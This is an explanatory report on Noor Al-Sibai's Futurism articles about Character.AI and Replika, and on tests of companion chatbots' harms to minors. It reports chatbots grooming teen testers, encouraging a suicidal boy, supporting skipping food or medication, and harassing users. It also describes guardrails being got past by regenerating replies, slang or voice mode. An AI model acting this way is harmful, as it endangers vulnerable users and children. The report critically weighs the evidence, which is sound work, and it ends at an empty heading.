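# Noor Al-Sibai's Coverage of Character.AI, Companion Chatbots and Harms to Minors

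## Noor Al-Sibai, Futurism and the companion chatbot companies

Noor Al-Sibai is a journalist who has written about artificial intelligence, spaceflight and medicine for Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York. Al-Sibai's coverage includes companion chatbots, programs that converse as a friend, partner or character instead of doing tasks. Two of the best known are Character.AI, which hosts millions of chatbot personas, most of them made by users, and Replika, which gives each user a single companion. Character.AI became popular with teenagers and some younger children, and parents began suing it over deaths and injuries in October 2024. The company closed part of its service to minors in November 2025.

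Futurism covered Character.AI closely through those years, with several writers reporting on it. Al-Sibai's colleague Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote most of the site's investigations of the company. It would be a mistake to credit Al-Sibai with Dupré's findings or the site's general tone.

### Al-Sibai's beats

Futurism's author page for Al-Sibai lists three recurring subjects: NASA and the private space companies, the effects of AI on media and society, and the pharmaceutical industry, especially the spread of GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. Al-Sibai identifies there as a "committed generalist", which seems fair, as companion chatbots are one of many topics Al-Sibai covers. Al-Sibai previously worked for Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors the US press, and for the websites Truthdig, Raw Story and Bustle. In 2024 Instar Books published Al-Sibai's *Myspace Scene Queens*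 in its "Remember the Internet" series.

It is unclear whether Al-Sibai still works at Futurism. The site's *About Us* page lists Al-Sibai as a staff writer, but the list looks old. It gives Dupré's name as Maggie Harrison and omits Joe Wilkins, who covered Character.AI for the site around the end of 2025 in *Children Falling Apart as They Become Addicted to AI*. Live Forever Club's *Noor Al-Sibai* (2025), a profile on an aggregator site, is better evidence. It gives the title "Senior Staff Writer" and lists an article of 8 August 2025 on the GLP-1 drug semaglutide and ageing. The profile is decent evidence that Al-Sibai worked at Futurism in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't show whether that continued.

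### Futurism's owners, format and headlines

Futurism grew out of a Reddit page. Press Gazette's *Recurrent buys Futurism* (2021) dates its founding to 2014, while the site's own account starts with a Knight Foundation grant in 2017. Singularity University, a company backed by Google and Deloitte, bought the site in 2019. Futurism's headlines later repeatedly described Character.AI as "Google-Backed". Recurrent Ventures, a digital media company that also owned *Popular Science*, bought Futurism in July 2021. Announcing the purchase in *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University*, Hebert (2021) credited the site's leadership with a "uniquely progressive voice". Recurrent's name was still in Futurism's copyright notice in 2026.

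The site promises that Recurrent does not interfere with its journalism. It makes its money from advertising and some commissions on product sales, so it has an obvious interest in headlines that people click on. Futurism's headlines often state a judgment, as in Dupré's "Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass." The sub-headings are often jokes, such as "He's not thrilled, y'all" on a story about Elon Musk telling a Tesla analyst to shut up.

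Futurism mostly publishes news, much of it short, along with longer features and interviews. The format matters to anyone using the articles as evidence, because a short item typically retells someone else's reporting and adds commentary. Wilkins's article, for instance, retells a *Washington Post* story about an 11-year-old girl who formed relationships with dozens of Character.AI personas. It summarizes the story fairly and mentions the *Post*'s partnership with OpenAI, but it does not independently confirm what happened to the girl.

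Futurism sometimes summarises its own reporting. When two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, Dupré wrote the main story, and a short Futurism item under the line "This is horrifying" repeated the allegations and linked to it. The two pieces cover the same lawsuit and are not separate findings.

The investigations, by contrast, add evidence that anyone can check. In March 2026, Futurism searched Character.AI by keyword and found personas that users had modelled on real mass killers, more than a year after Futurism's first report on the problem. Other testers use a decoy account, registered as a minor's, to see how a platform treats minors.

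### Who wrote what

One page of Futurism's archive of Dupré's work, covering roughly autumn 2024 to spring 2025, has a dozen headlines that name Character.AI and several more that call it a Google-backed startup or platform. The articles cover personas that groomed users who said they were underage, personas that promoted anorexia, imitations of a dead teenager, and the company's ties to Google. Futurism's *Maggie Harrison Dupré* page dates the original report on school-shooter personas to 17 December 2024.

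*Replika CEO*, by Futurism senior editor Victor Tangermann, is openly a commentary. It covers Replika and its founder's view that marrying a chatbot can be fine. Frank Landymore's best-known AI story is about the technology site CNET. Futurism's author page credits Landymore with revealing that CNET had published error-ridden articles written by AI.

Futurism was also covering companion chatbots years before the Character.AI lawsuits. In January 2022, Amiah Taylor's *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* credited the site with first reporting that some Replika users were abusing their chatbots and boasting about it on Reddit.

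Articles under Al-Sibai's by-line may include other people's work. Jon Christian, the executive editor, assigns and edits stories and, according to Futurism, often collaborates on pieces that carry a colleague's name. Editors at news sites also commonly write or approve the headlines, so a sneer in a headline is weak evidence of what Al-Sibai thinks, and the body of the article is a much better guide.

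### How a companion chatbot produces a reply

Every current companion chatbot is built around a language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies train the model further to favour replies people like and avoid replies that break the rules.

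The model does not normally change during a chat, and it has no memory of the user beyond the text in front of it. Whatever makes it seem like one particular person has to be supplied again at every turn. Designs differ, but when a user sends a message, roughly this happens:

1. An input filter checks the message. It may block it, or show a helpline notice if the message mentions self-harm.
2. The program assembles one long text out of the company's standing instructions, a description of the persona, as much of the earlier conversation as will fit, and the new message.
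3. The model writes a reply, token by token.
4. An output filter checks the reply and may suppress it or call for another.
5. The user sees the reply, and the program adds the whole exchange to the conversation it will supply next time.

The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the company's instructions, the persona description, the conversation so far, the new message and the part of the reply already written. The safety rules are in the company's instructions, so to the model they are just more text. The persona description, which a stranger may have written, and the conversation, which keeps growing, also influence the reply and can weaken the rules' effect.

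The description can be short. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1*, a guide for hobbyists, lists the six parts of the original format for these descriptions: name, description, personality, scenario, greeting and example messages. Character.AI calls the resulting persona a character. Users mostly come to characters for role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out a fictional scene.

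Guardrails are the training, filters and warnings meant to keep a chatbot from producing harmful replies, and even an innocent character can work against them. Suppose a user publishes a character called Old Tobias, a lighthouse keeper in 1890. The description says he forecasts the weather from the ache in his knee, has never been wrong, and always speaks as a man of his century. A visitor chats with him about gulls and storms for an hour, then mentions planning to take a dinghy out tomorrow and asks whether the sea will be calm.

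Under the guardrails, the chatbot should admit that it is a chatbot with no forecast and advise the visitor to check one, but under its description it should answer confidently about the knee. After an hour of confident answers, another is more likely. The output filter probably won't help, since a promise of flat water contains nothing it would flag. It is also unclear whether the dinghy is part of the story or tied up outside the visitor's house.

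If the guardrails always override the fiction, Tobias breaks character whenever anyone mentions the weather, and he can't play a lighthouse keeper well. A company that tightens its guardrails also risks losing the customers who came for the fiction. 404 Media described a revolt among Character.AI's users, who complained of "frustrating guardrails", adverts and usage limits, and called the product "lobotomized".

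Moderation, which means finding and removing characters or conversations that break a platform's rules, would not catch Tobias either, because he breaks none. It is the right tool for a character whose name and description already show the problem, such as one modelled on a mass killer, but it works poorly for a character that seems harmless until the conversation becomes harmful.

### Character.AI

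Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built chatbots at Google before they founded Character.AI. Futurism's short item on the Texas lawsuit described their chatbot, Meena, as one Google had judged too dangerous to release. Fortune (2025) wrote more cautiously that the two left in 2021 after Google reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had developed.

In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The first wrongful-death suit, filed two months later, also named Google's parent company as a defendant. Google told Futurism that the companies were "completely separate". Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR story, confirms that Google does not own Character.AI. "Google-backed" fairly describes where much of the money came from, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Google owns or controls the company.

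The service launched in September 2022, according to the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, and was open to anyone aged 13 or over. Qustodio's *Is Character AI safe for kids?* gives the minimum age in the European Union as 16 and attributes both figures to data-privacy rules. Qustodio sells parental-control software and benefits when parents worry, but its explanation is useful because it makes clear that the minimum of 13 was not based on a finding that the product was safe for 13-year-olds.

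For most of its history Character.AI also took users at their word about their age, which weakened its other protections. After the Texas suit, a spokesperson told NPR that teenagers got a separate model that was less likely to produce "sensitive or suggestive content". But a child who entered an adult's birth year would have got the adult version. Asking for a birth date is about the weakest form of age assurance, the term for any method of estimating or checking a user's age.

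Users have made millions of characters. NPR's examples include parents, girlfriends, therapists and "the goth". Futurism reported that many others imitate figures from video games and anime. The same article describes a study in which researchers interviewed seven teenagers and thirteen parents. Three of the teenagers said they used Character.AI, and none of the parents had ever used it. The sample is too small to show how common that gap is, but it suggests how a child could spend months on the service without a parent knowing what it was.

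How the company meant to make money is less clear. In *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, an explainer for the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, Camille Carlton put Character.AI's monthly users at over 20 million. She argues that companies like it have moved away from advertising and instead collect conversations to train better models. That incentive is plausible, since longer chats yield more data, but Character.AI turned to advertising as well, as users complained in 404 Media's reporting.

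From November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a character. It had previously made several safety pledges, which are public promises of new protections, often in blog posts announcing changes for teenagers. Outsiders cannot tell from a pledge whether the protections work.

### Replika

Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist from Moscow, lost her best friend in a car accident in 2015 and started coding a chatbot to replace him, as Rödder recounts in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). That project led to Replika, a companion app, in 2017. The company says it has more than 30 million users. Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 to found another company, and Dmytro Klochko now leads Replika, with Kuyda as an adviser.

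A Replika user builds one companion and keeps it. Replika has no public catalogue of strangers' characters to search, so Character.AI's kind of moderation matters much less, and the company's own design is more responsible for what the companion does. That design includes selling intimacy. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, describes an upgrade that changes the companion's status to "Romantic Partner" for a price. Selling that upgrade fits poorly with Kuyda's statement to Rödder that only a small number of people use the app for romance, and with her earlier statement to The Verge that the company was moving away from even talking about romance.

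They are also hard to reconcile with what happened in early 2023, when Replika disabled its companions' sexual replies. Users were furious, and the company reversed the change a little over a month later. Tangermann goes too far in taking the episode as a sign that many users do not fully grasp that their companion is not a person. The outrage is evidence of attachment rather than confusion, since people can be heartbroken over losing something they know is software.

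Replika's age checks have had much the same weakness as Character.AI's. It added an age gate in 2023, and Italy's authorities fined it in 2025 for breaking data-protection law. When Rödder pointed out that new users state their age without proving it, Kuyda replied that most users are over 30 and that demanding government ID would force the company to store extremely sensitive data. The privacy concern is reasonable, but many children could be using the app even if most users are over 30.

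## What Al-Sibai's articles report and argue

Al-Sibai wrote at least three Futurism articles on companion chatbots. They cover a revolt by Replika's adult users in February 2023, a lawsuit in October 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and a podcast interview with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt from around late November 2024. None deals with characters that imitate dead or notorious people, which Futurism covered in other articles.

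All three articles are short, and none reports a test of a chatbot or an interview with a user. The only original material is a statement from Replika's PR firm. The rest comes from Reddit posts, a court filing, a press release and the podcast. Al-Sibai's Futurism page mentions a "special interest in areas of conflict and ambiguity", though these articles contain plenty of conflict and tend to leave out ambiguity.

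### The Replika revolt

Al-Sibai's *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations* describes the reaction on Reddit when Replika's companions stopped engaging in sexual role-play. Some users said the loss had made them suicidal, and moderators of the Replika forum pinned a list of suicide-prevention resources. The article doesn't report how many users felt suicidal, and the pinned list mainly shows that the moderators were worried.

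Later reporting supports the accounts of distress, at least for some users. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who had "married" a companion called Lily Rose in the app. One day in early February, the companion began rebuffing him.

Replika's PR firm told Futurism, "We don't offer sexual interactions and will never do so." That was untrue. Butterworth's companion had sent him nearly nude "selfies", and Kuyda said the app no longer allowed adult content, which concedes that it once had. Replika also broke the second half of the promise in March, when it restored erotic roleplay for people who had signed up before 1 February, according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*.

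Al-Sibai could not have known about the March reversal, but had good reason to doubt the denial, having just described sexting as Replika's "premium offering". The article prints the statement without pointing out the contradiction, and instead includes a joke about the PR firm's name, Consort Partners. An attentive reader can work out that something is wrong, but saying so would have been more useful.

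The article also gives an incomplete account of why Replika made the change. Al-Sibai attributes it to "lots of bad press". There had been some, including Vice's *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023), which reported in January that users were complaining of unwanted advances. Al-Sibai seems to refer to these complaints when writing that the sexual content had spread to the free, supposedly non-sexual side of the app. The article treats this as recent, but the problem was probably older. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* describes research that found user reviews complaining of harassment as far back as 2017.

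The bigger omission is the Italian data protection authority's ruling against Replika on 3 February 2023. The authority objected that the app could expose children to inappropriate content, did not screen users by age and could manipulate emotionally vulnerable people. TweakTown presents the ruling as the cause of Replika's removal of sexual features, while OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023) says that regulatory concerns "partly" prompted it. The weaker claim seems right, since the main evidence is timing. Nexa Center's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* places the first complaints shortly after the Italian announcement.

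Al-Sibai's article doesn't mention children. It reads as a story about adult men and a company with an image problem, although one likely reason for the change was that children could use the app.

### The Setzer article, claim by claim

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Soon afterwards, Al-Sibai's *AI Chatbot Urged 14-Year-Old to "Go Through With" Suicide* retold her case from the complaint and a press release. A complaint gives one side's account, and its lawyers choose messages that help their client.

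The headline of Al-Sibai's article states as fact that the chatbot urged the teen to kill himself, whereas the headline of ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* adds that a lawsuit alleges this. Al-Sibai's first sentence attributes the claim to Garcia, so anyone who reads past the headline should know where it comes from.

The only support for "urged" is one exchange in the complaint, in which the character asked Setzer whether he had a plan. He said he did but was afraid, and the character replied that this was no reason not to go ahead. If the quotation is accurate, "urged" is a fair word for that reply.

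The *New York Times*, whose reporting Al-Sibai mentions, also printed an exchange in which the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. Al-Sibai leaves this out. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) went further, saying, based on an interview with the family's lawyer, Meetali Jain, that the character de-escalated "at no stage". The exchange in the *Times* shows that this claim is too strong. Even so, a chatbot that discourages suicide in one conversation and encourages it in another is not safe for a suicidal child.

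Al-Sibai states as fact that the chatbot had sexual conversations with him, and says it "seemed" to foster an attachment. ABC News attributes the "highly sexualized" conversations to the lawsuit. Both draw on the same filing, but Al-Sibai leaves out the attribution.

The complaint supports the claim that the chatbot was asking Setzer to "come home" just before he died, but the meaning of those words is less clear. In a role-play between separated lovers, "come home" would normally mean a reunion, and the model had only the text of the chat to go on. Setzer may have understood it very differently. Al-Sibai also calls this message "urging," which invites readers to treat it as a second encouragement to die. A better criticism would be that the chatbot was still role-playing with a boy who had talked about suicide.

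Al-Sibai presents the claim that the chatbot caused his death as Garcia's, at both the beginning and the end of the article. It remains an allegation because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and no jury decided it.

The article correctly reports that Character.AI let children use the service, and it gives the right minimum ages for the United States and the European Union.

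Al-Sibai reports that Character.AI responded with vague condolences and a privacy policy update, but the update was not to the privacy policy. The company called it a "community safety update", according to *Google-Backed AI Startup Announces Plans to Stop Grooming Teenagers* by Al-Sibai's colleague Tangermann.

The article calls the company's condolences "vague" but doesn't quote them, so its readers can't judge. The Decoder quoted the company's statement, which said it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and offered the family its deepest condolences. "Vague" is a harsh description of that statement, although it doesn't name Setzer.

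Al-Sibai also says almost nothing about the new protections beyond a quoted phrase about "new guardrails". Coleman's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat* reports that the company had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain terms, and had adjusted its models for under-18s. The pop-up is meant for conversations like the one in Al-Sibai's headline, so leaving it out makes the company's response look less substantial than it was.

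Al-Sibai's article plainly means that all these responses were "far too little and much too late", but the sentence is garbled and literally means the opposite, that it is "hard to see" them that way.

The new protections came too late for Setzer, but calling them "too little" was a guess, since the article offers no evidence about whether they worked. It was a good guess, because Futurism soon found dozens of suicide-themed chatbots still on the platform, as Tangermann recounted that December.

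The article's outline of the lawsuit is accurate, but its account of the company's side is the least reliable part. It includes no comment from Character.AI to Futurism and no indication of whether Al-Sibai asked for one.

### The Schmidt interview

A month or so later, Schmidt talked about AI partners on *The Prof G Show*, a podcast hosted by the business professor Scott Galloway. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Alarmed by Teen Boys Falling in Love With AI Girlfriends* recounts the conversation and connects it to Setzer's death. Schmidt worried that young people could become so obsessed with a "perfect" artificial partner that they lose touch with the real world. The article includes no comment from any chatbot company.

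Hetzner (2024), in *Gen Z men could ditch real women for AI*, and TechSpot both described the interview as being about young men rather than teen boys. "Teen boys" has some basis in the interview, because Schmidt did say that a 12- or 13-year-old is not ready for "every evil as well as every good in the world". But that remark seems to be about what children can reach online in general, while his comments about falling in love concern young men. The headline merges the two, which makes the interview sound closer to the Setzer case than it was.

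A second change is in the body of the article, where Al-Sibai paraphrases Schmidt as saying that algorithms lead young men to stumble across "extremist influencers or manipulative chatbots". In the fuller quotation given by Today in the Markets, Schmidt said that social media algorithms lead young men to "like-minded people who ultimately radicalize them". He doesn't mention chatbots in that sentence. The change matters because a recommendation algorithm that pushes extremist videos is a different problem from a chatbot that someone chooses to talk to every night, and the two probably need different remedies.

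Al-Sibai also left out Schmidt's explanation that young men are vulnerable because many traditional paths have closed to them. The omission makes the technology look like the whole cause.

This article drops the October article's caution about Setzer. Al-Sibai now writes, without "alleges", that he died after a chatbot "encouraged him to do so", and at the end that his "AI girlfriend pushed him to suicide". No court development in the meantime justified the change. The article also starts calling him "Setzer" without having said who that is, which suggests it was written in a hurry.

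### Where the blame falls

Al-Sibai's three articles together make a reasonable argument, though Al-Sibai never sets it out in full. Companies build chatbots that lonely or immature people are likely to fall for. The companies alone decide how those chatbots behave, and they can change a companion overnight. The law doesn't make them pay when someone gets hurt, so they have little reason to act until the publicity is bad enough.

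Al-Sibai says outright that such tragedies are likely to continue "without proper regulation", that Character.AI's response to Setzer's death was inadequate, and that there is some irony in humans "calling the shots" for the users of an AI companion. The idea that Character.AI is to blame for the death itself comes more from the headline, the missing attributions and the sub-heading "This is absolutely sickening."

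Al-Sibai doesn't blame the users who write characters, because the articles never mention them. The Daenerys character is called "one of the company's bots", and the article doesn't say that users create most of the characters on the platform. This omission probably doesn't matter much in Setzer's case, because the company's model wrote the replies, and a stranger who writes a description of a fantasy queen can hardly foresee what the character will say to a suicidal boy. It matters more for the characters that encouraged eating disorders or groomed children, which Al-Sibai mentions in the Schmidt article, because some users make such characters deliberately.

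Al-Sibai mentions investors once, finding it ironic that Google, Schmidt's former company, had put billions of dollars into Character.AI. The irony is a bit weak because Schmidt stopped running Google in 2011, and Al-Sibai doesn't argue in the article that Google was responsible for anything.

Al-Sibai paraphrases Schmidt as saying that Section 230 shields firms like Character.AI because it protects technology companies from liability for harm "caused by their products". That is too broad, because the 1996 US law mostly stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post on it. Whether it covers a chatbot's replies is unsettled, and there is a decent argument that it doesn't, since the company's own model produces them. When Character.AI tried to have Garcia's suit dismissed, it argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. A federal judge rejected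 the attempt in May 2025, as Futurism later reported, so existing law protected the company less than the article suggests.

Schmidt predicted that it would take "some kind of a calamity" to change regulation. Al-Sibai replied that it is hard to imagine anything more calamitous than Setzer's death. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures that year, 16 of which became law, though it links them to the growing use of chatbots rather than to any one death. Al-Sibai doesn't say what "proper regulation" would contain, so it is impossible to tell whether these laws would qualify.

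Al-Sibai's objection to Character.AI's safety pledges differs from the one Futurism became known for. Al-Sibai dismisses the October 2024 pledge because it came after a boy had died. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*, pointed out that the company was making its second set of promises in less than a month, and Tangermann compared each promise with what Futurism found on the platform afterwards. Their objection is much stronger because it rests on whether the protections worked, whereas a pledge that comes too late for one child could still protect others.

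### Adult users and minors

Al-Sibai's sympathy depends heavily on who is suffering. The Replika article describes users as "AI wife guys" with the "usual amount of internet dude pathos" and mentions their suicidal feelings alongside these jokes. The October article does not joke about Setzer.

The Replika article becomes less mocking as it goes on. Al-Sibai quotes a user who asked reporters not to take the community's trauma lightly and, after several paragraphs of mockery, admits that it would be easy to "laugh off the whole boondoggle". By the end, Al-Sibai takes seriously the users' main complaint that a company had changed their "refuge from loneliness" without considering what this would do to them.

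Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because an adult who pays for a sexual chatbot has made a choice that a 14-year-old can't make in the same way. But the contrast hides a conflict between the articles. Replika's users were hurt because a company suddenly restricted its chatbot, while in the Setzer article Al-Sibai faults a company for restricting its chatbot too little and too late. Stricter rules for everyone would protect some children but distress some adults who are already attached to their chatbots.

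The obvious solution is to apply the strict rules only to minors, but a company would then need to know which users are minors. Failure to identify them was one of the Italian regulator's complaints about Replika. None of Al-Sibai's three articles discusses how a company should check a user's age.

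## Harmful characters and moderation: what the tests show

Al-Sibai mentioned only in passing that Character.AI hosted characters that groomed children or encouraged eating disorders. Others, including Al-Sibai's colleague Dupré, campaign groups and academics, did the testing. Their results help show whether the harm came only from characters made by a few malicious users, which better moderation could remove, or also from ordinary characters, which would suggest a problem with the company's model and guardrails.

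Both kinds of character did badly in the tests, and the behaviour of the ordinary ones looks more serious. None of the tests shows how often real children receive harmful replies.

### Characters that advertised the harm

About a week after Character.AI promised better protections in October 2024, Harrison Dupré's *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* described characters whose public profiles were about suicide. Many claimed expertise in preventing it, though Dupré found no evidence that a real expert had made any of them. One, based on a video-game character, had 1.5 million chats. Its profile offered support for people with suicidal thoughts, but it opened the conversation by placing the user in a suicide scene. When Dupré asked another character for a helpline, it replied by asking why the user needed other humans.

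In Dupré's first 16 conversations with characters that offered mental-health support, the company's new helpline pop-up appeared three times, and only in response to two specific phrases. "I want to die" did not trigger it. The system seems to have checked messages against a short list of phrases without assessing what the user meant. When the pop-up appeared, Dupré could ignore it and continue the conversation.

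After Dupré sent the company questions, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up, apparently because the company had adjusted it, but all the characters were still online when the article came out. The pop-up result is probably out of date. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better to direct statements of suicidal intent, though the review isn't specifically about Character.AI.

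Dupré next investigated grooming. Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024) describes a character called Anderley, whose public profile advertised "pedophilic and abusive tendencies" and which had held more than 1,400 conversations. When told the user was 15, Anderley praised her maturity, urged her to keep the relationship secret and steered the role-play towards sex. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, who studies online child sex offenders at Purdue University, read the logs and called this "definitely grooming behavior".

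A filter sometimes cut off a reply, but the warning included an option to generate another, and the tester could repeat this until one got through. According to the article, the tester gave their own age as 15 or 16 in the chats. The article doesn't include the account's birth date, so it is unclear whether the tester was using the version of the service that Character.AI had adjusted for under-18s.

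These characters were easy to find. Their profiles contained words that a crude text filter could have caught, and Futurism found more of them through the site's search after Character.AI had replied. The company said that it moderated hundreds of thousands of new characters a day and conceded that it should have caught some of the wording. It also said that it had removed the characters Futurism had flagged, but one was still online and disappeared only after Futurism asked again.

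These findings are strong evidence of a moderation failure because the harmful descriptions were public, but they are weak evidence about prevalence. Anderley's 1,400 conversations are few for a platform with tens of millions of users, and some may have been with adults. The character with 1.5 million chats is harder to dismiss, although that count doesn't show how many people, or how many children, were involved.

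### Ordinary characters and children's accounts

In September 2025, two months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, ParentsTogether Action published a larger test in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, produced with the campaign group Heat Initiative. Adult testers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a decoy account for each, registering the 12-year-old as 13, the youngest age the site accepted. They then chose ten characters likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. Some, such as "Enticed Stepsister", had obviously risky descriptions. Others were Eeyore, Rey from *Star Wars* and a homework helper.

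Testers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They dropped 24 characters that gave little more than perfunctory replies, and held longer conversations with the other 26. Over about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence and self-harm, 58 as mental-health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

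The testers counted each reply with harmful content as one instance, so a single romantic scene could add dozens to these totals. The 296 instances of grooming are therefore messages, and it would be wrong to report them as separate cases. The testers' definitions were also broad. Grooming included simulated sex, but also flirting, excessive praise and cuddling by an adult character. Emotional manipulation included "mimicking human connection", which every companion chatbot does by design.

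The testers also divided the 50 hours unevenly. Even if they had one hour-long conversation with each of the 26 remaining characters, the total would be less than 39 hours, so they must have had several long conversations with some characters. The five-minute average mostly describes the characters that were best at keeping a conversation going. In some of these conversations, the testers raised the sensitive topics themselves.

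The individual conversations, which the campaigners published as transcripts, are more persuasive than the totals. The Rey chatbot told a fictional 13-year-old girl how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. The Eeyore chatbot told the same girl that the only two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. Eeyore's creator probably did not plan that reply, and a moderator who read the character's description would have had no reason to remove the character.

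The guardrails sometimes worked. They cut off several sexual scenes, and when the tester began to describe self-harm to Eeyore, they blocked the message and offered a helpline. But a slang term for self-harm got through, and Eeyore replied that it sounded nice. Elsewhere, a "therapist" character asked the 13-year-old her age, and the platform blocked her from answering. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, found in its own assessment of Character.AI that switching to voice mode removed the teenage guardrails for some testers.

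Some of what the campaigners found resulted from the company's choices, not from the people who write characters. When testers stopped replying, many characters sent notifications asking them to come back. A character the researchers published themselves went live immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

The guardrails may become less reliable in long conversations. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes a test of "therapist" characters on Character.AI. The chatbots at first discouraged the tester from abruptly stopping medication, but two later supported the tester in coming off antidepressants and gave personalised plans for doing so.

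The best evidence that harmful replies are not limited to a few stray characters comes from Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They had a language model play nine high-risk adults with problems such as depression and eating disorders. The simulated users went through 25 scenarios on Replika, and then on Character.AI with two popular characters that had neutral descriptions. The researchers classed 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful.

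Harmful replies typically offered warm support for a bad idea. When a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, Replika promised to help her stick to the plan. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal intent, but more than half its replies were harmful in three of the four eating-disorder scenarios. The company may have prepared for the most obvious danger and not for the others.

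The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model classified the replies, and it disagreed with the human label on about 13% of the Replika replies that the researchers checked, which is nearly as high as Replika's overall harm rate. The researchers also chose risky scenarios, so neither figure is the share of harmful replies in ordinary use. Even so, if roughly a third of the replies from neutral characters were harmful in those scenarios, removing characters like Anderley would leave most of the problem.

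### Comparison with general chatbots

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested whether any chatbot would do badly when a teenager describes a crisis. They compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general ones, the category that includes ChatGPT and Gemini. One researcher played a teenager in three scenarios with each chatbot, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

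| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companion chatbots | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Replied appropriately | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Replied with empathy | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |

The result for empathy is striking because empathy is a large part of what companion chatbots are supposed to offer. General chatbots are also built on language models and did far better in the study, which suggests that the underlying technology alone doesn't explain the bad replies.

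The study provides limited evidence about Character.AI because the researchers pooled the results for all 15 companion chatbots, nine of which set a minimum age of 18. The percentages for companion chatbots come from 45 simulated conversations. Brewster told Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the team had not compared the chatbots with real clinicians, which makes it hard to judge quality overall. In the same article, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who advises mental-health apps, asked whether the average teenager is at risk or whether these are "extreme exceptions", which can't be determined from the study.

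Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) found a similar gap with a much larger set of prompts. They put 5,000 questions to 16 platforms that host AI characters and got unsafe replies 65.1% of the time on average, against 17.7% for the baseline models. Their questions covered 16 categories of safety risk, so the 65.1% figure measures how the platforms handle difficult prompts. It would greatly overestimate how often a user chatting about harmless topics is likely to see unsafe replies.

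### Complaints about Replika

Replika is a useful comparison because, with no strangers' characters on the app, the company has nobody else to blame when a companion misbehaves.

For *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), the Drexel researchers Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. They discarded very short reviews, very long ones and those without a negative tone, which left 35,105. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human annotators read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

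The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the 35,105 negative reviews, but the rate among users could be well above or below that. It could be lower because most people who use an app never review it, and those who are upset are probably more likely to. It could be higher because the annotators checked few of the reviews that the model had not flagged, so they will have missed some complaints, and plenty of harassed users may have deleted the app without writing a review. Drexel University's summary confuses complaints with users when it states that 22% of "users" experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries. The figure is 22% of the 800 complaints.

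The reviews are better evidence about what went wrong. In 93 of them, users described a companion that started a romantic or sexual conversation and then prompted them to buy a subscription. Complaints surged around September 2022, when companions could first send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell sharply after it restricted sexual features in early 2023. The timing fits the company's product decisions quite well, though media attention could explain some of the rise and fall.

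Only 21 of the 800 reviewers identified themselves as minors. If those reviewers were truthful, this suggests that children were getting sexual messages from Replika, but it doesn't show how many.

According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, Replika publicly says that users can "teach" their companion to behave by downvoting bad replies or choosing a relationship style such as friend or mentor. But in 85 of the reviews, users described such controls failing, including one who had picked the "brother" setting to avoid being hit on. The company did not respond to Live Science.

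### The companies' defence

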